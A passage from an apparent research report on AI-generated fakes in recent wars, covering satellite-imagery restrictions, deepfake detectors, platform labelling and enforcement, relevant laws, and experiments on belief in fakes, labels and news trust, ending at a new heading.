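Investigators found substitutes, but these were slower or less detailed. Some bought images from Airbus for a few hundred dollars each. Bellingcat mapped damage with radar data from the EU's Copernicus satellites, which anyone can use. Washington Post reporters compared satellite pictures that Iran had published of its own strikes with the last available Planet images and with Copernicus data, and the Iranian pictures appeared to be genuine. The reporters counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more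 than officials had acknowledged. The method worked, but they published about two months after the war began.

The EU then also agreed in July to an American request to hold back images from two types of Copernicus satellite for 24 hours, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). *EU delays release of Copernicus images over Gulf of Oman* reports that the delay covers a zone in the Gulf of Oman that includes shipping routes to the Strait of Hormuz. Planet's images had begun to return by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026), but Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) describes access as only partly restored in November and adds that the limits had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Kevin O'Connell, a former US official, said that Chinese suppliers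 had quickly offered images of the same places.

### Field results against laboratory scores

The field evidence on detectors matches the laboratory tests. The Quint's fact-checkers found that Deepfake-O-Meter failed on viral videos of supposed missile strikes, and purpose-built detectors did no better than chance on that kind of footage in the laboratory. NewsGuard's false alarms on real war photographs are also consistent with the tests, in which human reviewers mistook real crisis clips for fakes.

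Chatbots are harder to compare because the laboratory tests gave them only the file. Grok did better once a reliable correction was online, so a laboratory score probably predicts a chatbot's answers in the first few hours better than its answers a week later.

Context checks succeed where detectors fail because they use different evidence. Reposting can destroy the traces that a detector needs but leave a street layout or a ship's deck easy to recognise. Detectors also can't catch recycled footage, because it is authentic. However, published checks make the method look more reliable than it is, because investigators seldom publish the cases they abandon. Professional editors also failed to catch the SalamPix pictures.

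### What can be forecast about speed and false alarms

For the most viral fakes in a new war, there is perhaps a 90% chance that at least one established fact-checker will publish a correction within three days. Investigators will probably need days to work out who carried out a disputed strike if they have fresh satellite images and video from the ground, and weeks or months if they have neither. If the United States is fighting, there is about an 85% chance that a major American satellite company will delay images by at least a day within the first month. Planet and Maxar (now Vantor) limited or delayed images of Gaza in 2023, but journalists had access to Maxar's pictures of Iranian nuclear sites during the June 2025 war.

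Some authentic images will almost certainly be called fake, and at least one widely published authentic image will very likely be the target of a supposedly technical debunking that gets more than 100,000 views in the first two weeks. The false positive rate of a particular tool is much harder to forecast, since five products ranged from 0% to 40% on the same 15 photographs. A useful forecast question would name the detector, its version and the set of authentic war images in advance, so that nobody could choose the tool after seeing the results.

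## Platform rules, audits and enforcement records

A correction helps few people unless a platform attaches it to the false post, slows the post's spread or stops paying its author. Platforms announce such measures but publish little that would let anyone check them. The best evidence comes from one case in which Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had to answer detailed questions, and from journalists who uploaded AI-generated content and counted how many posts were labeled.

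### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel attacked Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke, overlaid with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page presented itself as a news source, but the user who posted the video was in the Philippines. The video was AI-made. It showed unrealistic white birds, several commenters said it was AI, and AFP debunked a near-identical video from TikTok.

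The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a ruling by the panel Meta set up to review its content decisions, describes how the video stayed online. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's automated systems never ranked the reports high enough for an employee to look at them. Software that flags probable misinformation sent the post to outside fact-checkers the same day. None reviewed it, which was not unusual, because Meta flags far more posts than they can handle. Meta copies a fact-checker's rating only to identical and near-identical posts, and the added text may have prevented a match with the video that AFP had exposed. The post drew more than 700,000 views.

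One of the six users, apparently unaware that the video was fake, appealed to the Board, complaining that Meta allowed "terrorism acts" on its platform. When the Board took the case on 18 November, Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025) defended leaving the post up because Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes. Meta told the Board it had also considered the fact that no outside partner had flagged the post. The Board called this unacceptable because many of those partners were complaining that Meta had become less responsive.

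Meta also declined to label the video, saying too much time had passed. The Board then asked who ran the page. Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts for breaches that included misrepresenting identity and abusing engagement, which removed the page and the video. Until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Stars, a feature that lets viewers pay creators.

The Board overruled Meta on 10 March 2026, almost nine months after the post and eleven days into the next war with Iran. It agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video but held that Meta should have labelled it. A single case, chosen partly because it raised hard questions, can't show how often Meta fails to label such videos. But the Board also found several versions of the video, all unlabelled, on Meta's platforms weeks after the original post.

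### Meta's labels and its crisis protocol

Meta has three labels for manipulated media, and "AI Info" is the ordinary one. At the time of the Haifa case, Meta could add it automatically only to still images, by reading the data that many AI tools attach to their files. Video and audio got the label only if the person who posted them disclosed the use of AI, or if staff intervened. Someone posing as a news outlet will not disclose that the footage is synthetic.

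Meta's "High Risk" label is for digitally altered content that is particularly likely to deceive the public on an important matter. The "High Risk AI" label also requires reliable signs that AI made or altered the content. Only Meta's in-house policy teams can apply either label, after someone escalates a post to them. Nobody had escalated the Haifa video.

Even the strongest label doesn't reduce a post's distribution or remove it from recommendations, although users who try to reshare the post may see a pop-up warning. A "false" rating from a fact-checker does reduce distribution, so such a rating, which the video never received, would have done more than the label the Board ordered. Some Board members wanted Meta to demote labelled posts during armed conflicts.

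Meta's Crisis Policy Protocol, its special rules for wars and emergencies, had covered Israel since October 2023 and covered Iran from the start of the June war. The protocol gives staff extra resources and measures to choose from, but Meta told the Board that it led to no changes in automated moderation during the war, so the software processed the Haifa video with its usual models and thresholds. Meta also designated the war a "Trending Event" to help fact-checkers find viral falsehoods. It had fact-checkers in Israel and the Philippines but none in Iran.

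The Board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but Meta can reject the Board's policy recommendations, as WITNESS pointed out after the decision. Meta replied to the seven recommendations on 8 May. According to Mansour's *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, it declined to write a separate standard for AI content and said it already met the request to stop depending on outside partners to spot dangerous misinformation in a crisis. It described three others as partly implemented: displaying Content Credentials, improving detection, and adding provenance data and watermarks to the output of its own AI tools. It was still assessing whether it could apply the high-risk labels more often and publish the penalties for failing to disclose AI.

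Applying high-risk labels more often would have mattered most for the Haifa video, but the recommendation to do so has no deadline. Mansour, a co-chair of the Board, says a few earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years. Relations between the Board and Meta had not improved by September, when the Board criticised Meta's deepfake rules (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently and fundamentally inadequate'*).

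### X's payment rule

X acted faster in 2026. On 3 March, the fourth day of the war, its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that creators who posted AI-made videos of armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently after a second violation. The announcement, reproduced by 404 Media (2026), said posts would be flagged by a Community Note or by metadata and other signals from generative AI tools.

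The rule covers videos but not photographs, and applies only to creators whom X pays. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) notes that it was X's first requirement to disclose any kind of AI content. An offending post stays online and its author can keep posting, so the rule doesn't penalize state propagandists who don't depend on X's payments.

Many fakes will also set off neither trigger. Users can strip metadata from a file, and more than 90% of proposed Community Notes never appear publicly, according to research cited in *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, by Chopra, Dubey and Pestre. The share of notes that raters judged helpful was falling as mentions of AI rose.

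The financial penalty is small for most accounts. At Timothy Graham's estimate of X's pay rates, an account with ten million verified views a month would lose $240 to $360 over 90 days. Operators can also spread the risk across several accounts. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* reports that, according to Bier, one man in Pakistan was running 31 accounts that posted AI war videos.

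There is little evidence on enforcement. X said it had identified dozens of accounts spreading fake war videos, according to The Times of Israel's *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*. When AFP asked how many accounts had lost payments since the announcement, X did not reply. About a week after the rule began, Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP that the feeds he monitored were still flooded with AI content about the war. A paid account's AI clip of a "nuclear-capable" Iranian strike had drawn more views than Bier's announcement. These observations come from people looking for fakes, and nobody has measured how many fakes there would have been without the rule.

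Bier had also asked the businessman Grant Cardone to label an AI video of the Burj Khalifa on fire. Cardone ignored the request, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. AFP found the post still online with more than two million views.

X closed revenue sharing in September 2026 and replaced it with a scheme that pays for original posts. X's *Original Content Rewards Program* keeps the 90-day suspension written for the old scheme. It also excludes copied clips, posts with a helpful Community Note, and accounts that belong to political or government organisations. The ban on paying for copies may do more against fakes than the war rule, because so many fakes are reposts. A newly generated fake might still count as original, but it would break the separate ban on misleading content.

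### YouTube, TikTok and Telegram

TikTok's written rules are stricter than X's. They ban misleading AI content that depicts fake crisis events and require labels on other realistic AI content. YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic synthetic content since 2024. AI war videos still appeared on both platforms. TikTok carried the probable source of the Haifa video, and YouTube hosted the 26 AI-narrated war channels that DFRLab found.

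*The Great Retreat*, a 2026 white paper from the European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN), cites a study of six platforms in four EU countries. The study, which did not focus on war, found misinformation in about 20% of TikTok posts on public-interest topics, against 13% on Facebook, 11% on X and 8% on YouTube. The network also surveyed 40 European fact-checking organisations in mid-2025. Most credited Facebook, Instagram and, to a lesser extent, TikTok with acting on content after a debunk was published, but rated YouTube, X and Telegram poorly.

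In early 2025 YouTube also dropped its fact-checking commitments under the EU's code on disinformation, as did Google Search, Bing and LinkedIn. TikTok kept its commitments, but its fact-checkers work inside its moderation system, and the usual result is a video removed without public explanation.

Telegram's moderation decisions depend more on its founder, Pavel Durov. On 27 February 2022, three days into the invasion of Ukraine, he said Telegram might restrict channels in the countries involved if the war escalated, then dropped the idea within hours after users objected. In October 2023 he defended leaving a Hamas channel up, arguing that its warnings could help civilians. Telegram later blocked Hamas channels in the version of its app distributed through Google's store. Another company's app store can therefore influence Telegram more than public criticism does.

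### How often platforms label AI content

Indicator has run the most direct tests of AI labelling. In the first, published in October 2025, its journalists posted 516 AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own tool but no other AI videos, while Google and Meta often failed to label output from their own generators.

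The March 2026 test used more than 200 items made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator reported that every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

Many of the failures arise because companies mark their files differently. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed them. Meta AI marks its images with a photo-metadata field that IPTC maintains. It did not appear to add Content Credentials, the standard that the other platforms are more likely to read, although Meta sits on the steering committee of the coalition behind that standard.

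Both tests favoured the platforms, because the journalists used mainstream generators and left the marks in place, and a propagandist need not do either. Labelling rates for deceptive war videos are probably lower than in either test. Two tests with different numbers of items also aren't enough to measure how fast labelling is improving.

### From the bans of 2022 to the end of American fact-checking

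Meta stopped Russian state media from advertising within two days of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. By 1 March, Meta, TikTok and YouTube had restricted the state outlets RT and Sputnik in the EU, and the EU's ban took effect the next day. YouTube extended its block worldwide on 11 March.

Those decisions were easier than they would be in most wars. European leaders had already announced that they would ban the two outlets, and the American government opposed the invasion. Blocking a few known broadcasters is also much simpler than finding thousands of AI videos from anonymous accounts. How quickly platforms acted in 2022 is good evidence of how they treat an enemy state's official media when Western governments agree, but it is a poor guide to how they treat fakes when the United States is itself fighting.

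Platforms again made quick announcements after the Gaza war began. Within a week of the Hamas attack, Meta reported that it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 795,000 pieces of Hebrew and Arabic content in three days. It did not say how many violating posts it had missed.

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of the company's American fact-checking programme. Community Notes replaced it that spring. Fact-checkers continued to work for Meta elsewhere, including in the EU, so during the 2026 war European users could see professional fact-checkers' labels on Facebook posts, but American users could not.

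### The argument over crowd-sourced notes

Zuckerberg argued that fact-checkers were too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they created. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. On this view, a community note that needs support from people who usually disagree is harder to dismiss as partisan, and users can still judge the post themselves. Zuckerberg accepted that Meta would catch less harmful content as a result.

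The concern about mistakes has some support. EFCSN reports that in the first half of 2025, 83% of appeals against TikTok's removal of videos in the EU under its election-integrity policy succeeded. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all removals must be lower, but moderators were clearly deleting legitimate videos. The Oversight Board also holds that preventing people from being misled is not by itself a legitimate reason to restrict expression.

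Fact-checkers reply that they also oppose removing posts and prefer to label them. In the first half of 2025, EU users who saw Meta's fact-check warning cancelled between 53% and 66% of their attempted shares, depending on the country. Some would have cancelled without the warning, so its effect was smaller than these figures. EFCSN also argues that notes tend to arrive too late and are least likely to appear on polarised topics, where people need them most. During the 2024 European elections, fewer than 15% of the false posts that its members identified on X had a visible note.

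EFCSN compares the 900 Community Notes that became visible in the first six months of Meta's American programme with the fact-check labels Meta attached to about 35 million Facebook posts in the EU over a similar period. This exaggerates the difference in human effort, because Meta's software copies one fact-check to many matching posts and the notes programme was new, but it is a fair comparison of how many posts carried a correction. EFCSN has a stake in the argument, since Meta pays many of its members.

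Meta had fact-checkers during the war in the Haifa case, but none reached the video, which counts against relying on them alone. But notes also depend on fact-checkers. One in 27 proposed notes on X links to a fact-checking organisation, and notes that cite EFCSN members are twice as likely to reach consensus. Google has stopped funding several fact-checking efforts, including Full Fact, which it gave more than £1 million in the previous year. If these organisations shrink, volunteers will have fewer reliable sources to cite in the first days of a war. EFCSN proposes a "fast lane" that would let professionals' notes appear without waiting for consensus, but this would remove the cross-partisan test that makes notes attractive to the platforms.

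### What the law requires

Article 36 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets the European Commission act when a crisis seriously threatens public security or public health in the EU. It can order the largest online platforms to assess their contribution to the threat, take proportionate measures and report back. A board of national regulators must first recommend the order, which lasts up to three months and can be extended by up to three more. Each platform chooses its own measures. The Commission did not use this power over Gaza or the June 2025 war.

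These rules in the Act apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Telegram reported about 41 million in 2024, so it was not covered. Large platforms also have a permanent duty to reduce systemic risks, and the Act lists marking deepfakes prominently as one measure. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, but enforcement is slow. By early 2026 the Commission had opened 14 investigations and fined only X, according to EFCSN. The €120 million fine, issued in December 2025, concerned X's verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not false war content.

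Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, companies that provide AI generators must mark the output in machine-readable form, and anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. Both duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed more time for generators already on the market, and in May 2026 negotiators provisionally agreed to give them until 2 December 2026. If the final text kept that date, the marking duty began to apply to those generators only this month. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and people who use AI for personal, non-professional activity. These exemptions cover many of the likely producers of AI-generated content in a war.

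China's rules go further because they also bind the platforms that distribute content. Since 1 September 2025, AI generators in China have had to add both visible labels and marks hidden in the file. Platforms must check uploads for those marks and label the content as AI-made when they find one. If the file has no mark but the user declares AI use, the platform labels the content as possibly AI-made. If the platform finds only traces of AI, it can label the content as suspected AI.

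India's amended rules took effect on 20 February 2026, eight days before the war on Iran began. Large platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label synthetic content. They also have three hours to remove unlawful content after a court or government order, down from 36. A platform that fails to comply risks losing its protection from liability for users' posts. The checks depend on detectors, which make many errors on war footage. The short deadline also gives platforms little time to question a government order to remove authentic footage.

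### What can be forecast about platforms

There is about a 90% chance that Meta, X, TikTok or YouTube will publicly announce a new rule or special measure within a week of the start of the next major war. At least one of them did so in 2022, 2023 and 2026. The measure is more likely to concern labels, payments or staffing than the removal of content simply because it is AI-generated.

Evidence of enforcement will be much scarcer. If a platform announces a new rule on AI war content, there is perhaps a 15% chance that it will publish, within 30 days, how many accounts it has penalised under that rule. Labelling should improve as the laws take effect and more generators mark their files, but there is about an 80% chance that the next test like Indicator's will find at least one large platform labelling fewer than half of the AI items.

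Forecast questions should refer to a specific document, because companies edit their rules without notice. For example, a forecaster could ask whether X's page on creator payments will still include the 90-day suspension on 1 June 2027. X kept the rule when it replaced the whole payment programme, which suggests a probability of around 80%. But X reserves the right to change or cancel the programme at any time, and its text on AI war videos allows for changes as the conflict develops.

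A single owner can overturn any of these forecasts. Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, Musk controls X, and Durov controls Telegram. In April 2023, under Musk, Twitter dropped its labels on state-affiliated media, including Russian outlets. According to a March 2026 headline in Indicator, X had planned to rein in overseas accounts until Musk stepped in. Forecasts of platform policy six months into a war should therefore allow perhaps a one in four chance that at least one of these owners will have reversed a significant wartime rule, for reasons that may have nothing to do with whether the rule worked.

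## Experiments and surveys on belief and trust

Labels and corrections matter only if they change what people believe. Fakes can do harm by persuading people that a false event happened. Awareness of fakes can also lead people to reject authentic pictures, or to trust news organisations and institutions less in general. These effects can vary independently, and the evidence is strong for some and weak for others.

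Most of the experiments below report results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations moves an average person above about 58% of the comparison group. Political psychologists usually call that a medium effect and 0.1 a small one.

### Believing a fake

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own videos so that no participant could already have seen them. In one experiment, 275 Americans watched a minute of footage, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, in which a fictional local official admitted taking a bribe. An actor played the official in the real version, and software replaced his face with another man's in the deepfake version. Some participants first read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read that this particular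 video was a deepfake. After watching, everyone rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, fake video | Guilt rating, real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| "Deepfake videos exist" | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| "This video is a deepfake" | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group saw the real video with slot-machine noise drowning out the confession, and rated the official −0.29 on average. Without a warning, the fake was as convincing as the real confession. The specific warning removed more than half of the fake's effect, but people who had read it still rated the official 0.6 standard deviations higher than the control group did. In an earlier experiment with 175 people, the same gap was 0.96. Even participants who said they believed the warning were influenced by what the official appeared to say.

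These numbers probably overstate the effect a labelled fake would have in a war. The official was fictional, so viewers had no other evidence, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that some may have treated the video as part of the story they were asked to judge. In a real war, viewers can usually find other evidence, and many already distrust one side. Each group also had only 34 to 48 people.

The effect may also be short-lived. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* summarises experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which fake videos damaged politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks made people less likely to think the footage was real but did not repair the reputations. Most of the negative feeling faded on its own within a week. A fake released hours before a vote, a surrender or an evacuation could therefore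 matter much more than the same fake on an ordinary day.

### What labels do to the posts around them

In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed each of 7,579 Americans one social media post containing an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Labels reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in another.

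The labels' effect depended on their wording. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label reduced belief by 0.14, and a "manipulated" label reduced it by 0.27. In the second, a label saying both that AI had made the image and that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The plain label had little effect on whether people said they would share or like the post. Meta's ordinary "AI Info" label resembles the plain one.

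Every post in those experiments was false, so they could not show how labels affect belief in true ones. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people to rate news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-made images. Labelling the AI images reduced belief in false claims that appeared with them, as intended. But it also reduced belief in true claims with labelled AI images and increased belief in false claims with human-made images. Participants seem to have treated a missing label as a sign that the post was reliable.

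This side effect is a serious problem in war because recycled footage is human-made and so never gets an AI label. In the June 2025 war, fact-checkers found about three and a half recycled or miscaptioned items for every AI-made one. If both kinds drew the same number of views, a side effect a little under a third as large per view as the benefit of labeling would cancel that benefit. Platforms also fail to label many AI-made items, which would gain credibility too.

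Labels also disadvantage honest users. The literature review in *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites studies in which posts with AI labels drew less engagement, which gives creators a reason not to disclose. In an experiment in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), participants rated policy articles, including one on universal basic income, as less accurate when they were labeled as involving AI, though the label had few wider effects.

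### Disbelieving something authentic

The right-hand column of the table above shows the opposite error, disbelieving a real video. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered belief in a real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, again about 0.6 standard deviations. It lowered belief in the fake by twice as much, but that difference may be chance rather than a sign that the reminder helped people tell the two apart, because participants who had read it were no more likely to call the fake video a deepfake.

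Other experiments have found little evidence that general warnings improve people's judgement. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, participants watched four authentic videos and one deepfake after being told that at least one was fake. Only 21.6% flagged only the deepfake, and nearly half flagged more than one video. *Echoes of Doubt* showed 897 Canadian adults short films explaining how people can use ChatGPT and Midjourney to make either political disinformation or art. The films made them more likely to call online news false but no better at distinguishing true news from false. A government or newsroom that warns everyone about deepfakes during a war may therefore make people less likely to believe its own authentic footage.

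#### The liar's dividend as a measured effect

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether a politician gains by calling a true story fake. They ran five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about a real scandal in which a politician had made offensive remarks, although in two experiments some watched a video instead. The politician then either said nothing or claimed the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it now is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents.

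Falsely claiming that a written report was fake raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the claim appealed to uncertainty and by 0.21 when it blamed opponents. Blaming opponents raised support even among the other party's voters, by 0.17 standard deviations. In the first experiment, the share of people who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. In the last experiment, 44% of people believed that the politician had made the remarks when he stayed silent, compared with about 35% when he claimed the report was fake.

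The claim mostly failed against video. Only one of four tests found a gain (0.14 standard deviations), when a politician blamed opponents shortly after the 2022 midterm elections. Schiff and colleagues also compared the false claim with other responses to a written report. It beat an apology by 0.10, but its 0.06 advantage over a plain denial was too small to distinguish from zero. Calling a story fake may therefore add little to simply denying it. In a further test, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim could erase the gain.

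All this evidence predates cheap, convincing AI video. The proportion of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22% to 8% between the first experiment and the fourth, and it must be lower now, so video may be less effective against false denials than it was. The scandals in the experiments also involved retired politicians and embarrassing remarks. Much of the disputed evidence in a war is still photographs of the dead, which the experiments did not cover, and the people judging it often have strong reasons to want it to be false.

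#### Graves in Minab and a blanket in Gaza

Days after the strike on the school in Minab, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves for the children who were killed. According to *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called it AI-generated. Investigators then verified that it was authentic. The accusers distrusted the photograph because of who had posted it, and the Iranian state has dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication for decades. They had not carried out the strike and had nothing to hide. The United States benefited from the doubt without having to claim that the picture was fake.

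Saeed Ismail, a 22-year-old displaced from northern Gaza, went online to raise money to feed his family. Users of the social network Bluesky, with no government involved, accused him of being an AI creation because the embroidered words on his blanket were garbled. Garbled text is a well-known flaw of AI images, but misspelled English is also common on cheap textiles. He spent hours trying to prove that he was real. Potential donors lost nothing by wrongly doubting him, but he stood to lose money he needed.

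Neither case shows how many people believed the accusation. Twomey and colleagues (2023) looked somewhat more broadly, collecting 4,869 tweets about deepfakes and the invasion of Ukraine from the first seven months of 2022. They found that much of the misinformation in these tweets came from users who called real media deepfakes. Such false accusations were already common when convincing deepfakes were still very hard to make. Because the sample included only tweets that discussed deepfakes, it can't show how common this doubt was among Twitter users in general.

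Viewers can have good reason to doubt a video of a real event. On 15 June 2025, Iranian state media circulated a video of a strike on Borhan Street in northern Tehran. Alimardani and Gregory (2025) report in *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* that experts working with WITNESS found signs of AI in the video, while BBC Verify and GetReal's Hany Farid found no conclusive evidence of fakery. Other evidence confirmed the strike and its civilian victims, so a viewer who doubted the video would still have been wrong to conclude that nothing had happened.

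### Trusting the news less, and reading it more

The best field evidence on general trust comes from an experiment with readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Germany's largest non-tabloid newspaper. For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) invited readers to take a quiz in February and March 2025, and 17,199 did. Half saw three pairs of pictures and had to say which were AI-made. They got 28% right. The others saw similar but real pictures and had to say which country each was taken in.

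The AI quiz raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.31 standard deviations. It also slightly reduced their trust in every outlet they rated, including the newspaper itself. Average trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung fell by about 0.02 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Campante and colleagues estimated the overall fall in trust at 0.1 standard deviations in their working paper and 0.05 in a later presentation.

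Yet people who had taken the AI quiz used the newspaper more. Among about 6,000 readers whose accounts the researchers could follow, daily visits rose by 2.5% in the first three days. After five months, about 3% of the AI-quiz group had cancelled their subscriptions, compared with about 4% of the others. In Campante and colleagues' model, readers choose among sources that are all becoming less reliable, but a careful newspaper deteriorates more slowly than the alternatives, so its relative value rises even as trust in it falls.

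This is the strongest result against the alarm about trust, but it has limits. About 94% of the participants were already subscribers, and the control group rated its trust in the newspaper at 2.9 out of 3. The extra visits came from heavy readers, and light readers did not change their habits. In a country where few people have a news source they trust, the same warning might drive them away from news. The shock also seems to have worn off. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 1,683 different people in February 2026, it had no effect on concern, perhaps because everyone who was going to worry was already worried. The sample was large enough to detect an effect half the size of the original.

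Schiff and colleagues also found less damage than they expected. In four experiments, hearing a politician falsely claim that a story was fake had no measurable effect on trust in the media, compared with hearing no response. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after the false claim than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

### What the surveys show

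The largest regular survey of news trust is the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report*, which covers 48 countries and territories. The average proportion of people who trust most news most of the time peaked at 44% in 2021, during the pandemic. It fell to 40% in 2023 and stayed there through 2025, while AI's share of European fact-checks was rising. Differences between countries are far larger. In 2025 the figure was 67% in Finland and 22% in Greece and Hungary.

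The Institute normally surveys people in January and February and publishes in June, so the 2026 edition could not have captured much of a war that began on 28 February. The first edition able to measure the war's aftermath is due in 2027.

Gallup found in September 2025 that 28% of US adults trusted the mass media a great deal or a fair amount, a record low, down from 31% a year earlier. The figure was around 70% in the 1970s, and most of the decline since then happened before deepfakes existed.

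#### Rallying behind leaders

Wartime surveys are even harder to interpret, because people often rally behind their leaders when their country comes under attack. In the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology's surveys, trust in Zelensky rose from 37% just before the 2022 invasion to 90% that May. The deepfake of Zelensky surrendering appeared between the two surveys. It would be as wrong to blame fakes for later declines in trust, such as the fall to 64% by February 2024, as to credit the deepfake with this rise.

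Trust in Ukrainian television news fell faster. After the invasion, the main channels merged their news into a joint broadcast, the telethon. In the same institute's surveys, trust in it dropped from 69% in May 2022 to 36% in February 2024. War-weariness and complaints that the coverage was too rosy and too close to the government are more likely explanations than synthetic media. If fakes had an effect of the size found in the experiments, a fall this large would hide it.

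War does not always rally the public behind its government. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the Israel Democracy Institute found that only about a fifth of Jewish Israelis trusted their government, the lowest level in two decades. Many blamed the government for failing to prevent the attack.

Iran is the hardest case to survey because the state cut off most internet access from 18 June 2025. During the blackout, Iranians depended on state news that played down the bombing. When they got back online, they saw Israeli messages claiming that the strikes were precise and spared ordinary people. Alimardani and Gregory quote a resident of Tehran's Sattar Khan district who wrote to WITNESS after some access had returned that "Israel has nothing to do with us". Days earlier, Israeli strikes had killed a 23-year-old poet, Parnia Abbasi, and her family in the same district.

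According to Alimardani and Rigot, many Iranians also assumed that the authorities were inventing the civilian death toll, and distrusted Israeli warnings to evacuate. AI-made emergency alerts added to the confusion. But censorship and a long record of official lies had already left people without a source they believed, and would have misled the man in Sattar Khan even without AI.

### Do fakes change minds, or is doubt the larger harm?

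Some researchers think that fear of fakes is exaggerated. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue that supply was never the main limit on how much false content people see, because there was always plenty of it and most people saw little. Heavy consumers tend to be a small, committed minority looking for claims that suit what they already believe, so making fakes cheaper or more realistic changes little. Schiff and colleagues summarise related research in which one false message has little effect among the many other signals a person receives.

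Critics reply that this measures the wrong harm, because a fake that convinces no one may still make the next authentic picture easier to dismiss. Alimardani and Rigot use the phrase "ambient uncertainty", coined by shirin anlen of WITNESS, for a state in which every side has permission to reject documented evidence, and victims have to prove that their deaths and injuries were real. Alimardani described the situation in Iran to the Reuters Institute as a structural collapse of trust in authentic documentation.

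The evidence for the limited-effects view is stronger for opinions than for factual beliefs. Nobody has shown that a fake changed which side many people supported in any of the four wars, and the damage that fake videos did to politicians faded within about a week. But the bribery experiment shows that a fake can be highly persuasive when viewers have no earlier belief about the event. Wars produce events like this every day, such as the reported fall of a village or sinking of a ship. A person's loyalties may suggest whether to believe the report, but a neutral reader or a hurried editor has only the video. This is how the AI clip of the Evin Prison strike got into international news reports.

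Limited-effects researchers also tend to study whether people accept a fake as true. Alexios Mantzarlis, the founder of Indicator, told the Reuters Institute that most people scroll past war content too quickly to examine it, and that it stays in the back of their minds whether or not it looks realistic. The experiments with labelled deepfakes offer some support for this, although their participants watched the videos attentively.

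The evidence that people doubt particular authentic images is much stronger than the evidence that trust has collapsed across society. Experiments have repeatedly shown that warnings make people reject authentic material, and the Minab and Gaza cases show how this harms the people in the pictures. But news trust was flat in the Reuters Institute's survey from 2023 to 2025, false claims of fakery did not lower media trust, and the German readers went back to their newspaper. WITNESS may also overestimate the problem, because people send it images they already suspect.

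The two positions are closer than they look. The diaspora accounts that rejected the Minab photograph were protecting a belief they already held, as the limited-effects researchers would predict, and AI gave them a respectable reason to do so. If that is the usual pattern, the growth of synthetic media will make people harder to correct more than it will change which side they are on. The main exception is that voters from the opposing party also accepted a politician's false claim to some degree, which loyalty can't explain.

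The doubt argument therefore depends most on people with no strong loyalties, such as foreign publics deciding whether to support sanctions, or jurors and judges years later. None of the experiments described here tested such people on wartime evidence.

### Why trust is hard to forecast

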